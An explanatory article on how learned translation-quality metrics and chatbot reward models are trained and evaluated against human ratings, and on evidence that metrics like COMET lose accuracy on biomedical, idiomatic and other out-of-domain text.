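# How learned quality metrics degrade out of domain, and what that means for reward models

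## How learned metrics and reward models score text, and how they are checked against people

A quality metric is a program that gives a piece of machine-generated text, such as a translation or a summary, a numerical score that stands in for a person's opinion of it. Developers of translation systems rely on metrics because careful human evaluation is too slow and expensive to repeat every time they want to compare systems. The older metrics count words that the output shares with a human translation. Many newer ones are learned, meaning that developers fit a neural network to human ratings of past translations to predict the ratings of new ones. A reward model does much the same job for a chatbot. Its developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model that writes them.

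Learned metrics and reward models both learn from a limited sample of text, which covers certain subjects, certain languages and the output of the systems that existed when people did the rating. Researchers call text outside that sample out of domain. The worry is that scores for such text still look reasonable when people no longer agree with them. Translation researchers have an unusually long record of comparing metrics with human judgments. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) trace yearly comparisons at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, back to 2007 in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*.

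### Four kinds of metric

*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sorts translation metrics into four kinds by how they compute a score.

Surface metrics apply a fixed formula to words or characters. BLEU, the best known, calculates what share of the short word sequences in the output also occur in a reference (a translation written by a person), and lowers the score if the output is too short. The metric chrF does something similar with sequences of characters. Neither formula uses human ratings, and both can give a low score to an output that expresses much the same meaning as the reference in different words. For example, if the reference is "The doctor examined the child" and the output is "The physician looked at the boy", the two share only the word "the".

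An embedding metric partly avoids this problem. BERTScore uses a pre-trained language model to turn each word, in its context, into an embedding (a list of numbers). It then matches words in the output with words in the reference by how similar their embeddings are, so "physician" can get credit for matching "doctor". The language model was trained on a large amount of ordinary text, but not on ratings of translations.

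Fine-tuned metrics, such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, also start from a pre-trained model. Their developers add a few new layers and train on human ratings until the output approximates the scores people gave. "Learned metric" refers to this kind from here on. The extra training makes the metric accurate, but also dependent on the particular texts that people rated.

The last kind is the prompted judge, a general language model that receives a source text, a translation and an instruction to rate the translation. GEMBA did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The practice has since spread to newer and smaller models. WMT (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash among its planned baselines, and *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, uses a single prompt to get quality scores, lists of errors and corrected translations from open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.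 Prompted judges are hard to study out of domain. Zouhar and colleagues point out that the makers of closed models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell which test texts are new to the models.

Some metrics don't need a reference translation. COMETKiwi, for example, scores a translation against the source text alone, a task that translation researchers call quality estimation. Only metrics of this kind can be used when there is no human translation to serve as a reference.

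### How people rate translations

A learned metric can only be as good as the ratings it is trained on, and WMT has collected these in three main ways. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe all three in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, since they had data of each type.

Direct assessment (DA) is the simplest. A rater, usually not an expert, gives the translation a single score from 0 to 100.

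Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scores a translation by counting its errors instead of asking for an overall impression. Professional translators mark each stretch of text that contains an error, say what type of error it is, and label it minor or major. WMT describes a minor error as an imperfection that leaves the core message intact, such as awkward phrasing, and a major error as one that confuses or misrepresents the meaning. Each minor error generally adds 1 point and each major error 5, so a translation with two awkward phrases and one wrong fact scores 7, and a perfect one scores 0. Some authors negate the score so that higher is better. The weights are a convention, and others exist. When WMT converts marked errors to a 100-point scale in 2026, for example, it subtracts 2.5 for a minor error and 10 for a major one.

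Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines elements of the two. Raters mark errors as minor or major without classifying them by type, then choose an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves. In the 2025 round, the guidelines labelled 0 "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect" (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

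All of these schemes give noisy measurements. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate English–Japanese translations under a modified ESA, with different raters scoring each translation twice. When raters saw one translation at a time, two people scoring the same translation differed by 20 points out of 100 on average. Showing three translations of the same text side by side cut the gap to 17 points and the time per paragraph from 78 seconds to 54. WMT (2026) has adopted the side-by-side protocol for its human scores. Still, 17 points is roughly half the distance from "flawed" to "good", so a metric that disagrees with one rater may well agree with another.

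### How COMET turns a translation into a score

COMET is the learned metric that appears most often in research on domain shift. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) built it on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words in text from many languages.

The encoder processes the source, the translation and the reference separately. For each word or word fragment, it produces one vector per layer of the network. COMET combines the layers using weights learned in training, then averages over all the words to get a single vector for each text: s for the source, h for the translation (the "hypothesis") and r for the reference.

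COMET then joins six pieces into one long vector:

[h ; r ; h⊙s ; h⊙r ; |h−s| ; |h−r|]

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and the bars denote the absolute value of each entry. These combinations make it easy to detect where the translation differs from the other two texts. If the translation and the reference mean nearly the same thing, the entries of |h−r| should be close to zero. The vector s does not appear by itself because adding it helped in only 8 of 18 language pairs, and by a negligible amount in those.

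A small feed-forward network, the regressor, maps the long vector to one number. Training adjusts the regressor, and after a first pass the encoder as well, to make the mean squared error as small as possible:

loss = average of (predicted score − human score)²

If people scored a translation 0.9 and COMET predicts 0.7, that example adds 0.04 to the sum of squared errors. An error twice as large adds four times as much.

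The meaning of "human score" has changed over time. In 2020 Rei and colleagues trained three models. One was trained on 173,000 examples from information technology and the life sciences to predict how much editing a translation would need. Another was trained on 12,000 translated customer-support messages to predict MQM scores. The third learned from DA scores converted into rankings, using a different loss that trains the model to place the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference than the worse one.

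Zouhar and colleagues (2024) describe the later recipe, which trains a metric first on DA scores and then on MQM scores, with squared error as the loss. Juraska and colleagues report that WMT's DA scores run from 2015 to 2023 and cover nearly 50 language pairs, while its MQM scores begin in 2020 and cover seven. The metric thus learns from broad data first, then from a smaller number of more careful judgments. MetricX-25, Google's learned metric for the 2025 round, uses a variant of this recipe and is built on Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Its second stage mixes DA and MQM examples in equal parts, and a label in the input indicates which type of score to predict.

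Not every model named COMET has been through both training stages. COMET-22, the public version that WMT used as a baseline in 2025, learned only from direct assessments, according to Lavie and colleagues. Two papers that report results for "COMET" may therefore have used differently trained metrics.

### How a reward model learns from choices

People who compare chatbot answers usually pick one of two answers to the same prompt rather than giving each a numerical score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to build a scorer from these choices.

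A reward model starts with a language model that has already learned from ordinary text. The language model takes a prompt x followed by an answer y, with no reference answer, and produces a vector h for the two together. A linear head, which is a second vector u of the same length, converts h into a score. The reward r(x, y) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of u and h.

Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer that the person chose (y⁺) and the answer that the person rejected (y⁻). The link between rewards and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person picks y⁺ over y⁻ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

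P(y⁺ chosen over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training makes the choices that people did make as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all examples of

−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If both answers have the same reward, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer's reward is 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training will strongly push the chosen answer's reward up relative to the other's.

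Only the gap between the two rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, whereas a COMET score estimates the score a human rater would give. The preference data also don't record how much better the chosen answer was, so training treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one the same way.

Razin and colleagues call this design an explicit reward model and compare it with an implicit reward model, which has no linear head. The implicit model derives the reward from how much more probable the answer is under the trained language model than under the original one. Both kinds can use the same data and loss.

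Some translation metrics blur the distinction between ratings and choices. COMET's 2020 ranking model learned from pairs, and *PEAR* (2026) presents a family of metrics that take two translations at once and predict which is better and by how much.

### Counting agreement

Meta-evaluation is the testing of metrics against human ratings. The basic operation is to check whether a metric puts two texts in the same order as the human ratings do.

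Suppose a rater and a metric both score four translations of one sentence. The rater's scores are 90 for A, 75 for B, 60 for C and 35 for D. The metric's scores are 0.86 for A, 0.78 for B, 0.81 for C and 0.62 for D. The four translations form six pairs.

| Pair | Better according to the rater | Better according to the metric | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | yes |
| A and C | A | A | yes |
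| A and D | A | A | yes |
| B and C | B | C | no |
| B and D | B | B | yes |
| C and D | C | C | yes |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the same order, here 5 out of 6, or 0.83. Kendall's tau, a correlation statistic from 1938, subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order and divides by the total, which gives (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Tau runs from −1 for a fully reversed ranking through 0 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect match.

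The two numbers carry the same information. As long as there are no ties, every pair that is not right is wrong, so the share of wrong pairs is 1 minus the accuracy. Thompson and colleagues write out the consequence:

tau = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1

This identity is useful because the two research fields report different statistics. Translation papers often give tau, while papers on reward models give accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward. A reward model with an accuracy of 0.75 has a tau of 0.5. The ranking version of COMET reached a tau of 0.43 on English–German translations from 2019, against 0.25 for BLEU, which means that COMET put 71% of pairs in the right order and BLEU 62%.

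Papers also report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Unlike tau, it accounts for the size of differences between scores, but a single extreme value can dominate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which adding one outlier raises Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while tau is 0.82.

Translation researchers measure a metric's agreement with people at two levels. Segment-level agreement is how often the metric and people put two translations of the same sentence or paragraph in the same order. For system-level agreement, researchers average each translation system's metric scores and human scores over the whole test set, then compare the two resulting rankings of systems. System-level agreement is usually higher because averaging cancels random errors, though it doesn't cancel a consistent bias for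 or against one system.

The two levels can also rank metrics differently. In the 2025 WMT results that Lavie and colleagues report, GPT-4.1 as a prompted judge beat chrF at the system level, 0.85 to 0.79, but lost to it at the segment level, 0.49 to 0.55. Reward model accuracy resembles segment-level agreement, specifically the version that compares only translations of the same source, because the chosen and rejected answers share a prompt.

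Plain pairwise accuracy gives a metric full credit for a lucky guess between two systems that are practically equal. Soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and colleagues proposed and WMT has used since 2024, compares the statistical confidence that one system is better under the human scores with the confidence under the metric's scores. Suppose the probability of a difference that large arising by chance is 0.01 under the human scores and 0.40 under the metric's. The metric then scores 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 for that pair, where plain accuracy would have given it 1. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, part of a conference on spoken-language translation, uses the same measure for systems and a form of tau for segments.

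Ties are the greater complication at the segment level. Two translations without errors both score 0 under MQM, and 53% of the pairs were tied in the 2022 English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues analyzed. COMET-22 gave identical scores to 1.3% of the pairs. Counting only exact matches as ties would unfairly penalize a metric that outputs decimals, so they introduced tie calibration, which treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. The threshold is the one that gives the highest accuracy on the test data.

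Guessing does not score 0.5 on accuracy with ties. On the English–German data, a dummy metric that declares every pair a tie scores 0.534, and the best real metric scores 0.605. A coin flip that never declared a tie would score about 0.23. Rescaling these figures with 2 × accuracy − 1 therefore does not put guesswork at 0, so they are not comparable with a reward model's accuracy. The problem does not arise when only the scorer produces ties. Razin and colleagues count a tied reward as half right, which keeps guesswork at 0.5.

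Even without ties, the common scale is rough, because test sets differ in difficulty. The tau of 0.43 for COMET came from a test set that left out every pair whose DA scores differed by 25 points or less. Dropping those pairs makes sense because people judge them least reliably, but it also removes the hardest cases. A reward model faces a harder test than that when it has to choose between two good answers, and may face an easier one when the rejected answers contain obvious mistakes. The test set alone can change the result substantially. In the 2024 data, the same version of MetricX-25, under the same procedure, reached a segment-level accuracy of 56% on English–German and 69% on English–Spanish.

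*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that noisy human ratings make 100% accuracy unattainable on average, and it recommends reporting an estimate of the highest attainable accuracy with the results. Without that estimate, an accuracy of 70% could mean either a mediocre metric or a good metric tested on pairs that people disagree about.

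## Telling a worse metric from a harder test

If a learned metric ranks 70% of translation pairs correctly on news and 60% on medical text, it may be worse at judging medical translations, or the medical test may be harder for any metric.

Degradation, from here on, means a loss of agreement that the scorer causes and not the test set. To see the difference, write a metric's score as

score = a + b × quality + error

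The metric degrades on new texts if its errors grow relative to b, its sensitivity to quality, or become biased toward one system over another. If b and the errors are unchanged but agreement still falls, the test caused the drop.

### Translations of similar quality

A correlation depends on how large the errors are compared with the spread of quality in the test set. When all the translations are about equally good, errors that used to matter little decide the ranking. Statisticians call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation on the full range of translations, and let u be the standard deviation of quality in the narrower set divided by that in the full set. If the metric itself does not change, its correlation on the narrower set is

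r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The derivation starts by scaling the metric's scores so that their variance on the full set is 1. Differences in quality account for r² of that variance and errors for the remaining 1 − r². Narrowing the range multiplies the quality part by u² and leaves the error part unchanged, so the total variance becomes 1 − r² + r²u². The new correlation is the square root of quality's share of that total.

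With r = 0.8 and u = 0.3, the numerator is 0.24 and the denominator is √0.4176, or about 0.65. The correlation drops from 0.8 to about 0.37 even though the metric hasn't changed.

*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) reports a drop of this kind. The surface metric chrF correlates with human scores at 0.262 on all translations, but at only 0.137 on high-quality ones (those with no errors or only minor ones). Solving the formula for u gives 0.51, so halving the spread would be enough to produce the whole drop. Leaving out every translation with a 5-point error could easily do that. This is only a rough check, because the formula strictly applies to Pearson's correlation and assumes the metric's errors are the same size at every level of quality. Still, these two figures alone don't show that chrF is worse at judging good translations.

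Researchers can run the same check on a new domain. They measure the spread of human scores in both test sets, calculate r', and treat only a fall below r' as a sign of degradation.

Range restriction also affects comparisons between whole systems. In WMT's 2019 results, metrics seemed to fail on the best systems, because in 7 of 18 language pairs their correlation with human scores fell towards zero or below as the comparison narrowed to the top four. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, repeated the analysis with a sliding window, so that every comparison had the same number of systems. On German–English, BLEU's correlation was a perfect 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems, so a correlation over so few systems is mostly noise. The correlation also didn't follow quality consistently. It fell on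 English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality, and rose on English–Chinese, where they were close to it. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to settle whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve.

### One very bad system

A single terrible system has the opposite effect. Almost any metric gives it a low score, and that alone can pull Pearson's correlation close to 1. Mathur and colleagues recalculated the 2019 correlations without such outliers. The table shows results for BLEU and two embedding metrics: YiSi-1, which compares the output with the reference, and YiSi-2, which compares it with the source.

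| Language pair | BLEU, all systems → without outliers | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| English–Russian | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.98 | −0.77 → 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 1.00 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

On English–German, YiSi-2 looked almost as good as BLEU with the outliers included, but its scores for the 20 ordinary systems had no relation to the human ones. On Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the outlier too high, so leaving it out raised their correlations but also hid a real mistake.

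Mathur and colleagues identify outlier systems from the human scores alone, because removing systems on which the metric and people disagree would hide the metric's errors. They find the median score and the median distance from it, then multiply that distance by 1.483 to get a robust substitute for the standard deviation. A system is an outlier if its score is more than 2.5 of these units from the median. For example, if five systems average 40, 70, 72, 74 and 76, the median is 72, the median distance is 2 and the unit is about 3. The system at 40 is almost 11 units from the median, so it is removed, and the one at 76 stays.

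WMT has since dropped Pearson's correlation from its rankings. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) also removed one system, MSLC, which averaged 13.5 penalty points on English–German when the next worst had 5.1. Pairwise accuracy reduces the effect of such an outlier but doesn't eliminate it. Among ten systems, a very bad one appears in 9 of the 45 pairs, so a metric that gets those right and guesses on the rest scores 0.60 instead of 0.50. If the old test set had such a system and the new one does not, an unchanged metric will seem to have got worse.

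### Raters who disagree

Noisy ratings lower a metric's agreement with raters. Suppose each rating is the true quality plus random noise that is independent across raters. If two raters' scores correlate at ρ, a metric that measured quality perfectly would correlate with one rater at only √ρ. An imperfect metric's correlation with a rater would be its correlation with true quality multiplied by √ρ.

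If a metric's scores correlate with true quality at 0.75 on both news and medicine, and raters correlate with each other at 0.64 on news and 0.36 on medicine, the metric's correlation with a single rater will be 0.75 times the square root of the correlation between raters. That is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 on news and 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 on medicine. Under this model a metric can agree with a rater more closely than a second rater does, as it does here on medicine, because only the second rater adds more rating noise, so agreement between two raters is not the ceiling for the metric.

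Raters disagree more on some texts than on others. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical scores and 0 for chance-level agreement. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.667 before anyone draws even tentative conclusions. Agreement on the MQM scores that WMT collected in 2023 fell well below that. When human raters judged which texts contained no errors, they reached an F1 of 0.10 with each other, on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The texts were long, which gave raters many chances to disagree about small flaws. Almaghout and colleagues also found that agreement varies by domain and drops sharply for languages with little training data. Researchers most expect learned metrics to degrade in those same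 settings, so disagreement among raters could easily be mistaken for a failure of the metric.

The best check is to evaluate a second human rater in the same way as a metric. WMT collected two ratings per translation for 14 language pairs in 2025, and Lavie and colleagues used them to test how well the second rater and automatic scorers could identify translations that the first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. On English–Arabic, the second rater reached an F1 of 0.98 and the best automatic scorer 0.84, so the metrics clearly missed something that people can see. On English–Russian, the second rater reached only 0.13 and the best automatic scorer 0.16, so a low score on that pair is no evidence against a metric.

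Rater noise also makes the range restriction formula underestimate the fall in correlation. The spread of human scores includes this noise, which doesn't shrink when translations become more alike in quality, so the measured u is too close to 1.

Ratings can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In 2024, WMT's raters for English–German and English–Spanish judged translations of speech against an automatic transcript, while the human translations were based on an error-free version of what the speakers said. Freitag and colleagues report that one English–German human translation received 0.13 more penalty points than GPT-4 on social media posts but 1.36 more on speech. A metric that correctly preferred the human translation would have agreed less with the raters. Differences in strictness between raters are easier to fix, by rescaling each rater's scores to the same mean and spread. Zouhar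 and colleagues found this necessary to train COMET stably on MQM scores.

### Tied scores

Error-free translations tie under MQM, so their share of a test set affects how closely a metric can agree with the human scores. In Zouhar and colleagues' data, 45% of WMT segments had no errors, against 72% of biomedical segments. The chance that two randomly chosen segments are both error-free is therefore 0.45² = 0.20 for WMT and 0.72² = 0.52 for biomedicine. Some versions of Kendall's tau count tied pairs in the total but give no credit for them, so a metric that ordered every other pair correctly would score at most 0.80 on WMT and 0.48 on the biomedical data. Other versions leave ties out or adjust for them, so taus from different papers may not be comparable.

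Accuracy with tie calibration has the reverse problem, because every metric scores high on a test set with many ties. With Freitag and colleagues' results for 26 metrics, we can compare the best metric with one that declares every pair a tie. The last column shows the best metric's gain over the all-ties metric as a fraction of the gain that a perfect score of 1 would give.

| Language pair (2024) | Every pair a tie | Best metric | Share of the distance covered |
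|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.429 | 0.542 | 20% |
| English–Spanish | 0.680 | 0.689 | 3% |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.435 | 0.561 | 22% |

The metrics' accuracies are highest on English–Spanish, even though they show almost no ability to tell one translation from another on that pair. MetricX-25 scores 69% on English–Spanish, only about 1 point above the floor, and 56% on English–German, about 13 points above the floor.

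Ties can also penalize a scorer unfairly. In 2025 only about 19% of same-source pairs were tied in the human scores, so guessing at random without ever declaring a tie would have scored about 0.40. Claude 4 as a prompted judge scored 0.352, but it reached 0.833 at the system level, so it more likely gave many translations the same round number than judged them worse than chance. Tie calibration doesn't help here, because it can't separate equal scores.

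### Guessing from part of the input

A metric's scores can also agree with human ratings without measuring the quality of the translation. Suppose a test compares a translation of a dense legal sentence with a translation of "Good morning". Raters will probably find more errors in the first, and a metric could predict that from the source sentences alone.

In 2024 Stefano Perrella and colleagues built sentinel metrics to detect such shortcuts. Sentinels are trained on years of WMT ratings, like ordinary learned metrics, but each receives too little information to judge a translation properly: only the source, only the reference, or only the candidate translation. If a sentinel does well, the test has a loophole. Perrella and colleagues found that WMT's procedure at the time favoured metrics trained on human ratings, and raised the concern that leading metrics partly rely on accidental patterns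 in their training data.

The standard defence is to compare only translations of the same source. The source-only sentinel gives all of these the same score, so it can't rank them. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), the sentinel's result depends heavily on the measure of agreement. It scores 0.000 under two measures and 0.429 under a third, which is the score a metric gets by declaring every pair a tie. Under a fourth it scores 0.262 and ranks 13th, which is possible only if that measure compares translations of different sources. Under such a measure, a learned metric can get credit for telling hard sources from easy ones, and it could lose that credit on a new domain simply because the sources there are all equally hard.

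Comparing translations of one source doesn't stop the candidate-only sentinel. Lavie and colleagues report these averages for 2025:

| Scorer | What it receives | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only sentinel | source | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| COMET-22 | source, translation and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |

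The source-only sentinel performs at chance, as it should, but the candidate-only one beats COMETKiwi at both levels without access to what the translation is supposed to mean. Some of this performance is legitimate, since raters mark down clumsy writing and clumsy translations are often inaccurate too. But a scorer that relies on fluency would give a high score to a fluent mistranslation.

The shortcut also seems to work less well out of domain. At the system level in 2024, the candidate-only sentinel scored 0.822 on English–German and 0.610 on Japanese–Chinese, a pair that was new to the metrics. COMET-22 fell from 0.879 to 0.813. If a learned metric loses agreement because a pattern in the wording stops predicting quality, the metric has really degraded, even though its earlier score was partly undeserved. Reward models can be tested the same way, using a version that scores the answer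 without the prompt.

### Measuring the gain over a fixed formula

Correcting for all of this separately takes information that many test sets lack, such as a second rating of each text. Zouhar and colleagues instead compare two kinds of metric on the same texts and ratings. Their baseline is the average tau of three surface metrics: BLEU, chrF and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. For each domain they calculate

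gain = tau of the metric − average tau of the surface metrics

Surface metrics aren't fitted to ratings, so they have no training domain and can serve as a baseline for how hard a test is. Suppose a learned metric's tau falls from 0.40 on news to 0.30 on medicine. If a surface metric's tau also falls, from 0.25 to 0.15, the learned metric's lead is still 0.15, and the drop is probably due to a harder test. If the surface metric stays at 0.25, the lead shrinks to 0.05, which suggests that the learned metric itself got worse.

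The method assumes that the baseline works equally well everywhere, which is doubtful. BLEU's formula has barely changed since 2002, yet Mathur and colleagues cite a review in which its correlation with human scores on English–German and German–English varied from year to year between 2006 and 2016. They suggest that the correlation was low in the early years because rule-based systems, which were strong then, tend to get low BLEU scores. So although BLEU has no training domain, it suits some kinds of system better than others.

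Surface metrics also depend heavily on the reference. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs with good and poor references. With poor references, system-level agreement was 0.15 lower for chrF but only 0.04 lower for COMET-22. The languages also differed, so references may not explain all of this, but better references on a new test could cut COMET's gain over chrF by about 0.1 without any change in COMET. Zouhar and colleagues commissioned new professional references for their biomedical texts and had a separate group of linguists check them. If these were better than the WMT references, the method overstates the degradation. Embedding metrics don't resolve this, because in the 2025 data they were as sensitive to references as surface metrics were.

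Subtracting one tau from another also assumes that a difference of 0.1 means the same on every test. Range restriction shows why it may not. Two metrics with Pearson correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 would fall to 0.37 and 0.17 at u = 0.3, so the gap between them would shrink from 0.30 to 0.20 with neither metric any worse. (A safer comparison is the ratio between the two metrics' values of r/√(1 − r²), because range restriction multiplies both values by u and the ratio stays the same.)

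In the biomedical study, the surface and embedding metrics agreed with people more than they did on WMT data, while the learned metrics agreed less. Neither range restriction nor rater noise would make one kind of metric better and another worse, so this pattern is good evidence of degradation, though the exact size of the loss depends on what is assumed about both. Keeping the test set fixed and changing only the metric's training gives stronger evidence. Zouhar and colleagues did this by adding biomedical ratings to COMET's training data, and its agreement with people on the same biomedical test rose. The references, raters, ties and spread of quality stayed the same, so they cannot explain the rise.

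## Translation metrics on new subjects, languages and text lengths

In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, the organizers, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), advised developers to stop using BLEU. They concluded that learned metrics were better than surface metrics and "robust to different domains".

The test covered news, social media, e-commerce and chat, with about 500 sentences from each. Professional translators and trained raters scored the output under MQM for English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English. The organizers ranked the metrics in 201 settings, which differed in language pair, domain, level of agreement and other factors, and averaged the ranks. MetricX XXL came first with an average of 1.20, followed by COMET-22 with 1.32. The embedding metrics YiSi-1 and BERTScore averaged 3.27 and 3.88. chrF averaged 4.70 and BLEU 5.31, the worst average among the 13 metrics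 that use a reference.

These results are decent evidence that learned metrics would still outperform surface metrics on such texts, but weaker evidence that they are robust, because rankings don't show how large the difference is. COMET could lose most of its advantage over chrF on a new domain and still rank higher.

In the English–Russian ratings, a difference between domains could equally be a difference between raters, because each of the four raters scored all the systems on only one domain. One online translation system averaged 4.29 penalty points on social media and 0.68 on chat, and we can't tell from the data how much of that gap comes from the texts.

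### Biomedical translations

Two years later Zouhar and colleagues measured the lead on a subject outside the usual WMT ratings. They took 21 teams' translations of research abstracts from WMT's 2021 biomedical task. Linguists with medical experience made about 25,000 MQM judgments in 11 language pairs: English to and from German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, plus Portuguese to English. One linguist rated all the translations of a given document, so a strict rater could not put one system at a disadvantage.

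Biomedical text shared almost as much vocabulary with the WMT domains as news did. Zouhar and colleagues calculated an average overlap of 0.436 for biomedical text and 0.486 for news, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Raters labelled 52% of biomedical errors major or critical, compared with 26% in the 2022 WMT data. They classed 66% of the biomedical errors as fluency problems and 18% as accuracy problems, while the WMT split was nearly even at 47% and 44%. Biomedical segments with errors lost 7.6 points on average, compared with 4.1 for WMT segments.

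The average penalty over all segments was about the same in both sets, roughly 2.1 and 2.3 points, because most biomedical segments had no errors. The biomedical scores were more polarized, with many perfect translations and a few poor ones. Large differences in quality are easier to detect, which may be why surface and embedding metrics matched human judgments more closely on the biomedical test than on WMT's.

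Learned metrics did not benefit. COMET, BLEURT and the similar metric UniTE had a much smaller lead over the surface metrics than on WMT data, and in some cases fell behind them. BERTScore did not have this problem, nor did Prism, which scores a translation by how probable a paraphrasing model finds it and uses no human ratings.

The prompted judges GEMBA and AutoMQM also lost much of their lead, even though their developers had not fine-tuned them on WMT ratings. However, the closed models behind them may have seen WMT data during training.

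Zouhar and colleagues then looked for the cause in COMET itself, using English–German, Chinese–English and Russian–English. They retrained it with different amounts of DA and MQM data to test whether it had initially scored medical text reasonably well and lost that ability while training on WMT ratings.

| Training on WMT ratings | Tau on WMT text | Tau on biomedical text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
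| None | 0.118 | 0.071 | 0.047 |
| 1 epoch of MQM | 0.285 | 0.234 | 0.051 |
| 1 epoch of DA | 0.324 | 0.282 | 0.042 |
| 1 epoch of DA, 1 of MQM | 0.333 | 0.280 | 0.053 |
| 1 epoch of DA, 8 of MQM | 0.323 | 0.270 | 0.053 |

The difference hardly changes, so forgetting doesn't explain it. Training on WMT ratings helped almost as much on medical text as on WMT text, and one epoch of each type of rating raised tau by about 0.21 on both. The first row means little, because an untrained COMET's regressor has random weights. A harder test doesn't explain the difference either, because surface and embedding metrics did better on the medical text.

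Another possible cause was that XLM-RoBERTa, the language model inside COMET, had been trained on too little medical text. Zouhar and colleagues trained it further on biomedical text and tried the adapted model in both BERTScore and COMET. BERTScore improved as the model got better at predicting medical text, while COMET got worse. Prism also improved when they adapted the translation model it relies on. COMET's weakness therefore seems to come from its training on ratings.

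Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to the training data raised COMET's tau on the biomedical test from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328, close to its level on WMT text. The first 1,000 ratings accounted for more than 60% of the gain.

The improvement is modest in absolute terms, though Zouhar and colleagues call it dramatic. In a test without ties, COMET would order 66 of 100 pairs correctly instead of 64. The biomedical data contain many ties, so the change among untied pairs may be larger. The added ratings came from the same project as the test ratings and followed the same guidelines, so COMET may have learned how these linguists mark errors as well as what makes a good medical translation.

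Even without the extra ratings, COMET agreed with people better than any other metric on the biomedical test, though its advantage over chrF was smaller than on news. A ranking like the one from 2022 would have put COMET first in both domains without showing that difference. COMET was still the right choice for someone who needed a metric for medical translations, ideally with a thousand ratings of their own.

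The study covers only one new domain and scores each sentence separately. Zouhar and colleagues did not test system-level agreement, because WMT's biomedical task had too few systems.

### Slang, idioms and poetry

Research abstracts usually call for fairly literal translation, which is often wrong for other kinds of text. For example, the Chinese idiom "to draw a snake and add feet" means to spoil something by overdoing it, and a word-for-word English version doesn't convey that meaning.

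Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Mapping*, collected such cases from social media, culture-specific writing, poetry and literature, in Chinese and English. Ten systems each translated 753 source texts, for a total of 7,530 translations. The systems ranged from NLLB, a conventional translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least two people with translation degrees scored each translation on a five-point scale. Tian and colleagues used a single overall score instead of MQM because a misunderstood idiom tends to affect a whole sentence, leaving no clear stretch of text to mark.

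Older metrics, including learned ones, often gave high scores to literal translations that got the meaning wrong and low scores to idiomatic ones that got it right. Prompted judges generally agreed better with people, but their scores were inconsistent, and they still made mistakes on slang that appeared after their training data ended.

Tian and colleagues therefore built an evaluator that can search the web for an unfamiliar expression and compare several translations before giving a score. It beat existing methods by at least 3.2 points on a measure that combines system-level and segment-level agreement. The gain fits their diagnosis, since web search supplies facts missing from a model's training data, but the comparison step may account for some of it.

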